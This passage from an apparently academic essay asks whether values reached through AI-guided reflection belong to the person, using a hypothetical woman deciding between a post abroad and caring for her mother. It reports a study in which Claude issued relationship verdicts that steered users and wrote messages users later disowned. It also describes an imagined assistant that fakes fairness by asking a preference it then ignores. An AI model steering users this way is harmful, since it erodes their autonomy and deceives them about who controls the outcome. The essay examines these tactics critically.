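*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, run early that year, with 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words of guided reflection on the past year. Half, chosen at random, then wrote three personal goals. The other half received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflections and worded in the first person, and they had to retype them exactly.

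| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Quality of the goal's form, scored by an AI judge (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt ownership two weeks later (1–7) | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

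The first difference amounts to 1.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 83 times in 100, someone who wrote her own goals would report more ownership than someone who received hers from the AI. Human raters confirmed on a sample of 90 goals that the AI's were more specific, measurable and so on. The drop in felt ownership was largest for people with little general confidence in their abilities, and they may well be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

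The figures for action are less secure. They rely on self-reports from the 332 people who returned, about equally many from each group. People writing their own goals could also pick something they were already doing. Chi's team calculated that felt ownership accounted for about a third of the effect on action, but the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The researchers measured ownership before anyone had acted, so the action can't have caused the feeling. A third factor could still have caused both, since a goal that fits someone's existing plans will feel like her own and be easier to pursue.

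If a designer had used later endorsement to decide whether the goals the AI wrote were these people's own, many would have rejected the goals, and it isn't clear whether they would have been right. The goals may not have matched what they cared about, as the low scores for "what I truly want" suggest. Or the goals may have matched, and people disliked having someone else put them into words. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people identical goals with different accounts of who wrote them. Until someone runs it, a refusal to endorse a goal is weak evidence that the goal doesn't reflect a person's values. Waiting may not help, because the gap in felt ownership was still large after two weeks.

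Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and let the AI suggest revisions. This seems sensible for getting people to act on their goals, but it also lets designers increase people's sense of ownership without giving up any control over the reflection. An assistant could take Ines through the care first, wait until she leaned towards staying, and then invite her to write the decision in her own words. She would probably feel that the decision was hers, but that feeling would come from the writing, and the template would still have influenced what she wrote.

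### Defending positions they had not taken

In other experiments, people endorsed views they had just rejected. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 volunteers to rate how far they agreed with a series of moral statements on a clipboard. The researchers then used a conjuring trick to swap two of the statements for their opposites while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism, for example, now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. They asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

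Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one of the altered statements. The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues later used the same method during a Swedish election campaign to move people's answers on political issues into the opposing camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered summary of their politics.

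Some of them may have been polite or read the statement carelessly the first time, but a follow-up makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered participants' answers in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. In the first, people corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the position.

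So a person can sincerely endorse a view, give reasons for it and still hold it a week later, even though it began as a change somebody else made to their answer. Frankfurt's test would have trouble excluding such a view, at least once the person held it wholeheartedly. Asking people to justify their conclusions may strengthen the attachment it is supposed to check. The experiments are limited because they used survey answers that people had given minutes before, and Ines would surely notice if the assistant told her she had decided to go abroad. But she might not notice a smaller error in its summary of an earlier evening, such as a claim that she had called her career less important than her family. She might then find reasons for it if the assistant asked her to explain.

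Christman's test handles this case better, because many participants would presumably disown the altered answer once they learned about the trick. But the test works only if the person is given a true history. If only the assistant remembers what Ines said and the order in which they discussed it, her endorsement depends on the assistant's honesty and accuracy. It would depend on them less if she had her own notes from each evening, including one from before the first conversation.

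## How could a fair procedure give authority to its result?

Ines's approval of her decision is weak evidence that the decision is her own, because the conversations may have produced the approval too. A defender of the assistant could look instead at how she reached the decision. A result has procedural legitimacy when the way people reached it gives it authority, whatever its content. A lottery's result has it, since nobody needs to show that the winner deserved the prize.

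### Cakes, trials and bets

The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes three ways a procedure can lead to a just result. He illustrates the simplest with several people dividing a cake, where the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. If he can cut accurately and wants as much cake as possible, he will make the pieces equal. People know what the fair result is before they pick a procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in cases of much practical interest.

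A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this result. Even when everyone follows the law carefully, the court may convict an innocent person. We can call this a miscarriage of justice because his innocence doesn't depend on the verdict.

Pure procedural justice has no such independent fact. Rawls's example is gambling. Suppose four friends bring £50 each and make a series of fair bets. The bets are fair because the expected gain is zero, everyone bets voluntarily and nobody cheats. If one friend ends up with all £200, that distribution is fair, or at least not unfair. Any other division of the £200 would have been equally fair if the bets had produced it.

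Ines's evenings with the assistant are like the trial if one of the two lives is better for her and talking usually, but not always, reveals which. They are more like the bets if only the reflection settles what she should want.

### The argument from fairness

The case for the procedural answer takes the comparison with betting seriously:

1. No standard independent of the procedure fixes the right endpoint of a person's reflection.
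2. Where no independent standard exists, a fair procedure can make its result right.
3. So a fair reflection procedure can make its endpoint right.

Path dependence would then be expected, and would no longer be an objection. Two evenings of fair betting can end with different winners, and nobody concludes that one of the evenings went wrong. Rawls says a practical advantage of pure procedural justice is that nobody has to keep track of everyone's changing circumstances. Similarly, the engineer would have to defend the template, but he would not have to decide whether a botanist ought to stay with her mother, which he is badly placed to judge.

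Enoch's watch example shows why the first premise matters. The watch's owner wants it to be accurate, and it would make no sense to ask whether it was fair. If there is also a truth about what Ines should want, we should judge a procedure by how often it reaches that truth. A template that steered everyone towards caring for a parent would be biased, but it would still be more reliable than an even-handed one if caring were nearly always right.

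Enoch thinks that people ordinarily assume there are such truths. According to Sobel, Enoch argues that this assumption best explains why people try to imagine an option fully before they judge it. The assumption may be false, as Enoch allows, so the fact that people make it doesn't refute the first premise. But Ines may well believe that she is finding something out. An assistant that relied on the premise would have to tell her that its procedure was fair and that there was nothing for her to find out.

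The premise is also false of part of what she reflects on. Her mother's illness has a likely course, and there are facts about what daily life at the post would be like. The assistant needs to be accurate about these matters, because a fair procedure can't make a wrong prognosis right. Fairness could give authority only to her conclusions on questions these facts don't settle.

### Conditions on a fair procedure

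Rawls attaches conditions to the second premise. He says that whatever outcome a pure procedure produces is just, at least within a certain range. A limit of this kind would let a designer reject a reflection that ended with someone wanting only to suffer, but the designer would need an independent standard to set the limit. Background conditions matter too, since bets are fair only if people enter them freely and in fair circumstances, which rules out a bet by a man who has to gamble to pay his rent.

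For an AI adviser, the most important condition is that people actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from a series of fair bets, so if it were enough that such a series was possible, almost any distribution would be fair. Even an excellent forecast that one of the four friends would win would not entitle him to the others' money before they had played.

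An assistant that estimates what Ines would want after reflection she hasn't carried out is like the forecaster. Its estimate may be good advice, but it lacks the authority a fair procedure would give it. In the toy model there is also no single result to estimate, because the result depends on the order of topics. A defender of the argument therefore has to give up the most convenient use of idealised reflective preferences, in which the machine reflects and the person receives the result.

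### Why not flip a coin?

In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (1997) challenged the view that majority decisions are legitimate simply because majority rule is fair. If fairness were enough, a community could choose its laws by flipping a coin, which is at least as fair as voting. Estlund assumes that citizens would have no strong moral reason to obey a law chosen this way. If a vote gives them a stronger reason, something other than fairness must explain why.

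Estlund considers two ways that discussion before a vote might give the result authority. The first is that it makes voters' convictions "more genuinely their own". But a community could hold the discussion and then choose at random among all the proposals that still had supporters, which would be just as fair as a vote and perhaps fairer to unpopular views. The second is that discussion gives better reasons more influence. Estlund replies that calling some reasons better already relies on a standard that does not come from the procedure. By the same reasoning, an engineer who says that his assistant helps people respond to good reasons can't also claim that only the procedure makes their conclusions right.

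Estlund's own view is epistemic proceduralism. A decision is legitimate if the procedure behind it was fair and if people can defend that procedure, in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, as more likely to find right answers than chance or any other available procedure. A legitimate decision may still be wrong. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, a longer version of the article, Estlund explains why he doesn't require decisions to be correct. Nearly half of the voters may think a law is unjust, and if only just laws were legitimate, they would deny that it bound them.

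To gain this kind of authority, Ines's assistant would need to be right more often than chance, which requires a right answer to her question. Estlund counts a standard for right answers as independent as long as it doesn't depend on the procedure people actually used, so an ideal reflection that Ines never carries out could supply one. If every well-informed, careful version of her would stay, then evenings that lead her to stay have reached the right answer. But if some of those versions would go, depending on what they heard first, the standard gives no answer to her question.

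In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter (2008) classes Estlund's view as a form of Rawls's imperfect procedural justice and defends a pure version instead. On her view, a democratic decision is legitimate if the process that led to it was politically and epistemically fair, with no further standard of correctness. She thinks the strong form of the coin objection fails because it treats deliberation only as a way of selecting an option. Unlike a coin toss, deliberation also helps people learn from one another, form their preferences and decide which questions to take up. Peter accepts a weaker objection, that theories based on fairness alone do not make clear what this learning contributes.

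She also objects that standards of correctness encourage people to see anyone who still disagrees after a decision as mistaken, when the dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. An assistant built on her view would have a reason to record Ines's remaining doubts instead of trying to remove them.

*Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* objects that Peter's view cannot answer the challenges facing pure procedural theories. It is at least unclear why some conditions of inquiry count as epistemically fair. Openness to criticism, for example, seems valuable largely because it helps people correct their errors, and an error is a failure to meet some standard.

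Peter's reply suits a single person better than an electorate in one respect. Once Ines has formed a preference, no separate vote remains for a coin to replace. But chance can enter earlier. Suppose the engineer, wanting to be fair, lets a coin decide whether each user hears about the post or the care first. In the toy model, Ines starts at 0 and ends at +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so her expected movement is:

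½ × (+0.5) + ½ × (−0.5) = 0

This matches Rawls's condition that a fair bet has an expected gain of zero. The engineer no longer favours either answer, yet the coin toss has determined whether Ines goes abroad, and she will think the arguments did. She would have heard the same two arguments either way, so what she learned explains why she is better informed but not why she reached this verdict.

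A defender might accept this and reply that if neither life is better for Ines, she loses nothing by letting chance choose, just as friends lose nothing by tossing a coin between two restaurants. That seems right, but then an honest assistant would report that her reflection left both options open. It would have no grounds for telling her that she really wants to stay.

### Approval that the procedure produced

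Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) gives a reason to doubt that Ines's acceptance of the procedure could add the authority that fairness lacks. Williams asks how a legitimate state differs from one group's successful domination of another. A state that claims authority owes each of its subjects a justification, and its power to coerce them can't be that justification. Their agreement doesn't always settle the matter either, because a state can drill people into agreeing. Under his critical theory principle, acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it is "produced by the coercive power" that needs justifying.

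An assistant that Ines can switch off does not coerce her. But Williams had put the idea more broadly in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), in a passage quoted in Aytac's *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022). If someone learns that her only reason for accepting a moral claim is that somebody's power led her to it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. Aytac reads the principle as a ban on circularity, since it rules out justifying power by the beliefs that power creates.

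Suppose the template puts the care first, and Ines says at the end that this was the right order because family obviously comes before a career. If the order led her to think so, her approval adds nothing to its authority. A company couldn't defend the template by pointing to thousands of users who agreed with her.

The word "only" makes the principle less threatening, since Ines also has her mother's illness and her own affection as reasons. The principle most threatens the endorsements of people who were close to undecided, because theirs are the answers that the order determines in the toy model.

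A counterfactual question can help identify the suspect cases. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams as asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force. For Ines, the corresponding question is whether she would approve of the care-first template if she had gone through the other one. Nobody can put her through both versions independently, but researchers could randomly assign people to the two templates and then ask everyone to judge both. If each group preferred the template it had used, its approval would be poor evidence for that template. If both groups preferred the same one, the preference would at least not have come from having used it.

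Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Good teaching also produces approval of good teaching. Suppose the conversations helped Ines question her family's assumption that daughters nurse their parents, and she values the conversations for that reason. A strict reading of the principle would discard her approval along with the brainwashed subject's. Aytac raises a related objection to using the principle as a test of state legitimacy. Some people accept a state's justification because the state's power over others is part of their social identity. The principle would reject their acceptance, although in Aytac's view the state isn't dominating them. The principle seems more useful as a reason to ask for other evidence than as a reason to ignore what users think. A designer who cites users' approval should also have reasons for the procedure that someone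 who had never used it could assess.

### Seeming fair and being fair

Aytac distinguishes whether people accept a justification from whether it is acceptable. Similarly, a reflection procedure can have perceived legitimacy, meaning that people regard it as fair and its results as binding, without having the authority they attribute to it. In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that people judged a procedure fairer when they could voice their views, even if those views had no influence on the decision.

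An assistant could easily exploit this. Each evening it could ask Ines which topic she wanted to discuss first, thank her, and then follow the template anyway. She would probably consider this assistant fairer than one that never asked, but the designer would have just as much control over where she ended up.

Her judgment might be partly correct. Listening to people can show them respect even if their views come too late to change anything, as when a doctor hears out a patient's family after a treatment has failed. Here, though, the question leads Ines to believe that her answer will matter, so asking it is closer to deception than to respect. User ratings cannot distinguish between the two cases, but an auditor could by checking whether people who asked for different topics got them. Ratings of fairness, like feelings of ownership, can rise without any change in who controls the result.

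### Legitimate, but not hers

Suppose the assistant passes all these tests. It is accurate about the facts, it treats both options fairly, Ines really carries out the reflection, and people who have never used the procedure can see why it is a good one. The reflection ends with the answer that she should stay. Ines can't fault the process, but she says she still doesn't want to stay.

Estlund's theory allows a voter on the losing side to believe that the election was fair, that the new law binds her and that the law is a mistake. Rousseau held that when the majority votes against a citizen in a well-run assembly, she should also conclude that she was wrong about the general will. Estlund rejects this and quotes Rawls's remark that citizens submit their conduct to democratic authority but not their judgment.

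Greater reliability would not easily change Estlund's mind. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 voters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. An assistant could simulate 1,001 versions of Ines and report their majority view. Estlund replies that a dissenter's grounds for believing the voters are better than chance are no firmer than her grounds for believing this result is wrong. If the same template had guided all the simulations, Ines would have a further reason for doubt, because an error in the template could push them all the same way.

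In politics, losing voters only need to obey the result. Many people have to live under one law, and a fair procedure lets them settle on one without first agreeing about what is right. This kind of authority could also matter to the people around Ines. If the result was legitimate, her brother might be entitled to plan around her staying, and the assistant might do nothing wrong by drafting the letter that turns down the post. But this concerns what other people may do and leaves open whether the decision is her own. Fairness alone is not enough to make it hers on any of the main accounts of ownership.

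Rawls and Estlund use fairness to settle claims between people, but Ines is one person with conflicting concerns. The assistant could give each concern an equal hearing, but that is fair only if the concerns deserve equal weight. Whether they do is part of what she is trying to decide, and a designer might dispute it.

The numbered argument therefore needs another premise, that if a fair procedure makes a result right for a person, the result is also her own. The betting example doesn't support this premise, because the friend who lost £50 owes the money whether or not he identifies with the outcome. But he owes it partly because he agreed to the bets, and Ines's relation to her result might be different if she had chosen the procedure herself.

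## Does choosing the procedure make its result yours?

Suppose the assistant lets Ines decide how she will reflect. Before the first evening she reads about several procedures, including working through the arguments alone, bringing in her brother, and talking to people who have faced the same decision. She picks one and sets the order of topics herself. If she ends up wanting to stay with her mother, she can't blame an engineer for putting the topic of care first.

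There is a good case for letting Ines choose the procedure. She knows things about herself that the designer doesn't, for example that she tends to agree with whoever spoke last. She will also have to live with the result. And if no independent truth settles what she should want, nobody is an expert on it, so nobody has an obviously better claim to pick the procedure. Her agreement might also bind her to the result, as agreeing to a bet binds the loser to pay, but it would also have to make the values she ends up with her own.

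### Conditions a person would accept

The philosopher Connie Rosati gives the most careful form of this idea in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). The paper criticises "full information" accounts, on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. It starts from decisions such as whether to live a religious or a secular life, where a person would come to love and hate different things depending on which she picked.

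Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, describes two objections it draws from such cases. The first is that the fully informed adviser may be too different from the person she advises. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults could understand their discomfort only through empathy, and if she lacks it, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants it. The second objection is that an adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would no longer have a stable personality on which to base a preference for either. Norlin replies that this makes such an adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove her impossible. He adds that both objections concern complete knowledge, so they might not apply to an adviser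 who knew only what the person herself was capable of knowing.

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati turned the first complaint into a condition. Roughly, something can be good for Ines only if she would want it for her actual self under certain idealised conditions, and only if she would care, under ordinary good conditions, about what she would want under the idealised ones. Ordinary good conditions require only that she has the information normally available and isn't drunk, delusional or in great distress. The idealised Ines therefore has authority only if the actual Ines would grant it on a normal day. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for something to be good for her.

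This rules out some bad procedures. A calm and rested Ines wouldn't care what she would want after hypnosis, but she probably would care what she would want after meeting people who had nursed a parent. The obvious way to find out which procedures she cares about is to ask her, but her answer is good evidence only if she gives it under good conditions. If she picks a procedure at midnight after a call from the hospital, she may pick one she would reject the next morning.

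*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's argument, defends the full information account against another of her worries. Rosati held that the account identifies a person with her current motivations, and so cannot easily answer the question of what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motivations. The thesis replies that ideals are themselves part of what motivates people. A designer could act on this by asking Ines what sort of person she hopes to become. But if she admires both devoted daughters and dedicated scientists, she will be as divided as before.

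A more serious difficulty is that people may accept bad conditions for reflection. A devout man may trust only the conclusions he reaches through prayer, while his sister trusts only those she reaches with a spreadsheet. If there is a truth about what is good for each of them, the conditions they accept may not reveal it, and they may reject the conditions that would. If there is no such truth, they can't be wrong about it, but more then depends on their acceptance, so it matters a great deal which of a person's attitudes count as acceptance.

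### Present attitudes or better ones

Critics of idealised preferences have raised a dilemma. Either Ines's present attitudes determine which procedure has authority over her, or the attitudes she would have after some improvement do.

Her present attitudes may conflict. On Monday, after seeing her supervisor, she thinks she should reflect alone. On Thursday, after dinner with her brother, she thinks a decision about the family belongs to the family. If the assistant asks which of these views represents her better, her answer may depend on the day too. She wanted a procedure because she was divided, but she is divided about procedures for much the same reasons, so telling her to choose the one that best represents her doesn't help.

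It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should overrule a person's other attitudes. A procedure that demands consistency may require Ines to give up either her ambition or her sense of duty. Even if she favours that procedure, her liking for consistency is only one of the things she cares about. Higher-order attitudes don't always seem to deserve precedence. When a man enjoys a colleague's failures and wishes he didn't, most people side with the wish. But many would side with a man's love for another man over his wish to be rid of it, if that wish comes from shame his parents taught him.

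Finally, if the right procedure is whichever one Ines now prefers, she can't prefer the wrong one. Yet people seem to make this mistake. Someone might choose to stop reflecting after a single evening with a charismatic preacher. People also judge procedures by their results. If Ines's favourite method led her to conclude that she should never speak to her mother again, she would probably abandon the method, because her approval of it depended on the other things she valued.

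Using the procedure Ines would choose if she were better informed and thinking more clearly doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to specify "better informed" and "more clearly", and that specification is itself a reflection procedure. If it is also the one she would choose under those idealised conditions, the account is circular. A designer could avoid the circularity by stipulating a procedure, such as deferring to what ten copies of Ines would choose after a year of discussion. But if she asked why it wasn't a hundred copies or ten years, any answer he gave would rest on his own judgment. She could instead approve each small improvement before the next is made, which would avoid one large leap, but she would still need a starting point and a way to order the steps.

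The choice of procedure may not matter where most procedures reach the same conclusion, as they probably do on some questions. Hardly any sensible reflection would end with Ines abandoning both her mother and botany to collect bottle tops, so she can safely dismiss that life without first finding the correct procedure. Agreement among procedures can rule out many options in this way, but it doesn't help her choose between the post and caring for her mother if the procedures disagree about that.

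A different response is to deny that any hypothetical version of Ines has authority over her. What she would want after a given procedure is then one more fact about her, and she has to decide how much weight to give it. This fits Gloor's view that people create some of their values by committing themselves. If Ines learned that a procedure she had picked would make her cruel, she could refuse to adopt the result, and it would be strange to tell her that her earlier choice bound her. On this view, a result becomes hers through what she does once she has it, and picking the procedure is only preparation.

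### Three satisfied graduates

The circularity might seem less troubling if a person who had gone through a procedure would choose that same procedure. Such a procedure is self-ratifying, and a designer might propose to trust any procedure that passes this test. Suppose Ines has a free month and three honest ways to spend it.

| Procedure | What she values most afterwards | Why she would choose it again |
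|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with her relatives | Being there for her family | "Nobody should decide something like this alone" |
| Solitude at a field station | Her work | "I had to get away from them to think clearly" |
| A silent meditation retreat | Peace of mind, without the post or the care | "I was too attached to both" |

All three pass, and they lead her to three different lives. This can easily happen because people judge a procedure partly by its result, and judge that result by the values they now hold. A procedure that gives someone new values will therefore tend to give her a reason to be glad of it. The hypnotist who got round Frankfurt's test could get round this one too, by leaving Ines grateful.

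Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If people who finish a programme regularly wish they had done something else, the programme has failed by the standards it gave them. A designer can therefore use self-ratification to rule out procedures, but too many pass for him to choose one this way. Ines could choose between the remaining programmes by asking which she prefers now, but she would then be relying on the present attitudes that were already in conflict.

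### Rules that survive their own use

Economists have studied a similar problem for groups, using a stricter test. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson consider groups that require a fixed number of votes to change anything. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule could win the number of votes that the existing rule requires for a change.

A hypothetical gardening club with five members has to decide how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Two keen members support every proposal. The other three are more cautious, and each supports some proposals and opposes others, independently and with the same probability. All five care equally about every decision.

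Raising the number from three to four matters only when exactly one cautious member supports a proposal. Each cautious member then has a two-in-three chance of being an opponent, so all three would like the number raised. Raising it from four to five matters only when exactly two cautious members support a proposal. Each then has a two-in-three chance of being a supporter, so none of them wants this second increase. The keen members always want proposals to pass, so they also prefer four to five, though they would like two or three even better.

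| Votes needed now | Members who would rather need four | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The three cautious members | They replace the rule |
| Three | The three cautious members | They replace the rule |
| Four | None, since this is the present rule | It survives, because only the two keen members want another |
| Five | All five | They replace the rule |

Four is the only self-stable number in the table. Simple majority rule is not self-stable because a majority would vote to replace it. Barberà and Jackson show that some groups have no self-stable rule if they must use the same number of votes for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule. If a group can adopt a separate rule for amendments, some self-stable combination always exists.

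Semih Koray's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (2000) sets a stricter standard. A rule must select itself from any set of rivals, whatever the members' preferences, when members rank rules by the outcomes they produce. Among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorship meets this standard. It selects itself because the dictator prefers it, which doesn't show that it is fair.

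Barberà and Jackson's analysis assumes a group whose voters can be counted, so it doesn't easily apply to one conflicted person's ambition, duty and affection. Ines is still trying to work out, among other things, whether her duty and affection amount to one voter or two, and how many votes her ambition deserves.

The larger difference is that reflection changes the voter. The cautious gardeners remain cautious after living under the four-vote rule, so their acceptance of it is some evidence that it suits them. If a rule could turn cautious members into keen ones, a club could make many different rules stable by changing the minds of the members who opposed them. Self-stability is a demanding test because the people who judge the rule stay the same, whereas a self-ratifying procedure helps shape the person who judges it.

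The separate rule for amendments may still be worth copying. Ines could decide in advance to change the way she reflects only if she wants the change on three different mornings. That would protect her from one evening's mood, but not from a lasting change of outlook caused by the procedure.

### Consent to becoming someone else

Ines's later approval proves so little partly because the procedure has influenced her by then. Her agreement beforehand doesn't have that problem, but it is hard to agree in advance to an experience that may change you, as the philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise, and some change what people want. Having a first child may do both. In Paul's best-known example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already accepted, and they all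 say that it's wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it. They are sincere, but they are judging after the change, so their approval is the same kind that Ines's three graduates gave.

Months of guided reflection could be transformative too. Ines could read a complete description of the procedure and still be unable to imagine caring more about her mother's comfort than about her work. She would then be consenting to a procedure whose result she couldn't evaluate.

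Consent to medical treatment suggests the limits of Ines's agreement. A patient who accepts an operation knowing that it may weaken her hand has no complaint against a careful surgeon if it does, but accepting the risk doesn't mean she wants a weak hand. Similarly, Ines's permission makes it acceptable for an assistant to take her through conversations that may change her, but it doesn't follow that the values she ends up with are her own. Her permission is also weaker when nobody can foresee the result. People volunteer for trials of new drugs with unknown side effects, but researchers have to tell them that the effects are unknown and let them leave.

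Being free to leave is a weaker safeguard in reflection than in a drug trial. A volunteer who feels ill has a reason to leave, but if a procedure is changing Ines's values, the change itself may make her want to continue. She could write down in advance the results at which the assistant must stop, such as losing the wish to visit her mother. These limits would protect what she cares about now, but also any prejudice that reflection might have corrected. How many she should set depends on how firm her convictions are, because someone with firm convictions has more to lose by exposing them to reflection than someone who has hardly any.

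Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Ines could consent on those terms without knowing the result, because she would be agreeing only to find out what she would value. But that consent would not include agreeing to live by those values.

### Approval in real conversations

Evidence from ordinary AI use gives another reason not to rely on what people choose and praise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal actions to the AI. They rated the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values.

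Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A discussion of whether Ines should leave her mother would be closer to the first group.

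The users had usually asked for what they got. When they handed over moral judgments, nearly all explicitly requested verdicts, and few pushed back. Some asked whether they were in the wrong in a relationship, and Claude told them their partner was toxic and they should leave, without helping them work out what they valued. In a separate set of conversations users had submitted with feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

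These ratings call for caution, partly because another Claude model labeled the severity of each conversation, although its labels were within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time. People who send feedback may also not be typical, and they may rate a conversation before acting on the advice. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the approval could reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case some users got what they wanted and would stand by it.

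Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of such misjudged actions in 0.018% of conversations, which leaves out anyone who never came back to complain. Most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. The researchers detected no case in which a user had actually made a moral judgment at odds with her own values, but their method could detect one only if she noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

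If a company let users choose between reflection procedures and kept the ones they rated highest, Sharma's results suggest that it could end up with procedures that encourage people to hand over their judgment. Training could reinforce the problem. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to give the higher-scoring ones. Although this model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

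Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can "make a path feel chosen" when the person has had no real opportunity to test or contest it. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they knowingly confront a choice that will transform their lives and is hard to reverse. They convert when something overrides their agency and moves them into a new outlook, and they drift when small steps commit them to a life before they notice. One of Ji's examples is a student who takes up computer science because AI has made the subject look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was meant to lead to.

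Ines could drift in this sense even if the assistant asked her permission at every stage. She might agree to find out about unpaid leave, then to price a stairlift, then to tell her mother she is thinking of staying. By the time the assistant asked for her decision, going abroad would mean breaking what her mother took for a promise. Ines would have approved every step without ever facing the choice between staying and going abroad.

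Ji argues philosophically and doesn't measure how often this happens. The argument also needs a way to tell harmful influence from ordinary influence, since families and teachers shape people's ambitions too. Ji accepts this, but replies that AI can compress slow, revisable influences into a quick path that looks settled. That worry is plausible for an agent that keeps asking for a decision, as the one in Soh's trial did, but it applies less to an assistant that gives people time and keeps the alternatives in view. Ji recommends keeping lasting records of the assumptions behind AI advice and giving people opportunities to return to paths they gave up. Both would help Ines more than a button asking her to confirm her choice.

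### What the choice is good for

The user's choice of procedure still matters a good deal. If Ines refuses to reflect under hypnosis, the designer has no right to use it on her, however wise the results might be. She can adapt the procedure to her own weaknesses, and she has a specific complaint if the assistant departs from it. Being able to choose a procedure and leave it also gives her some of the practical authority over her life that Oshana thinks autonomy requires.

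Choosing the procedure may also help with Christman's test. If Ines set up the conversations herself, she is less likely to feel tricked when she looks back at how she came to want to stay. That would be reasonable, because nobody used the order of topics to steer her.

In the toy model, putting the care first leads Ines to stay, whether she or an engineer chose that order. If she chose it without knowing what effect it would have, she made a decision the engineer would otherwise have made, but she didn't control its result.

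Even the choice of procedure was only partly hers. Somebody else wrote the procedures, decided which ones to offer and described them in ways that could influence her. If she had picked nothing, the assistant would have started with one of them anyway.

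## How do defaults and menus shape the choice of procedure?

On her first evening, Ines opens the assistant and finds four ways to reflect. In Socratic questioning, the assistant asks why she holds each view and what would follow from it. Journaling gives her written questions to answer alone. In the debate, one AI voice argues for taking the post and another for staying with her mother, and she judges. She can also talk with two simulated future selves, one who went abroad and one who stayed. Socratic questioning is already ticked, and below it is a button marked "Begin".

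Socratic questioning is the default, the procedure that applies if she makes no choice. The menu is the set of procedures on offer, with their order, grouping and descriptions. Whoever designed this menu made at least six decisions.

| What the designer settles | In Ines's menu |
|---|---|
| Default | Socratic questioning starts unless she picks something else |
| Order | Journaling comes last, below the edge of her phone screen |
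| Grouping | Questioning and debate appear under "Think it through", the future selves under "Explore" |
| Labels | "Meet the woman you could become", instead of "Talk with an AI character" |
| Omissions | No procedure involves her mother |
| Cost of switching | Changing procedure later deletes her notes |

The option missing from the menu may matter most. Half of Ines's question is about her mother, so an obvious first step is to ask her mother what she wants. Ines can still do this, but she is less likely to think of it while comparing four procedures that involve only her and a screen. A missing option is also harder to notice than a default, which appears on the screen and can be undone with one tap.

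Labels can also favour an answer. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, proposes nine roles for AI helpers in virtual and augmented reality. In one illustration, a retiring athlete compares a future of drift with one of purposeful mentorship. Few people would choose a future described as drift, although a retired athlete might be very happy without plans. Piumsomboon admits that choosing what to show people is a normative act, and wants users to be able to inspect and revise such choices.

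### Why people keep the default

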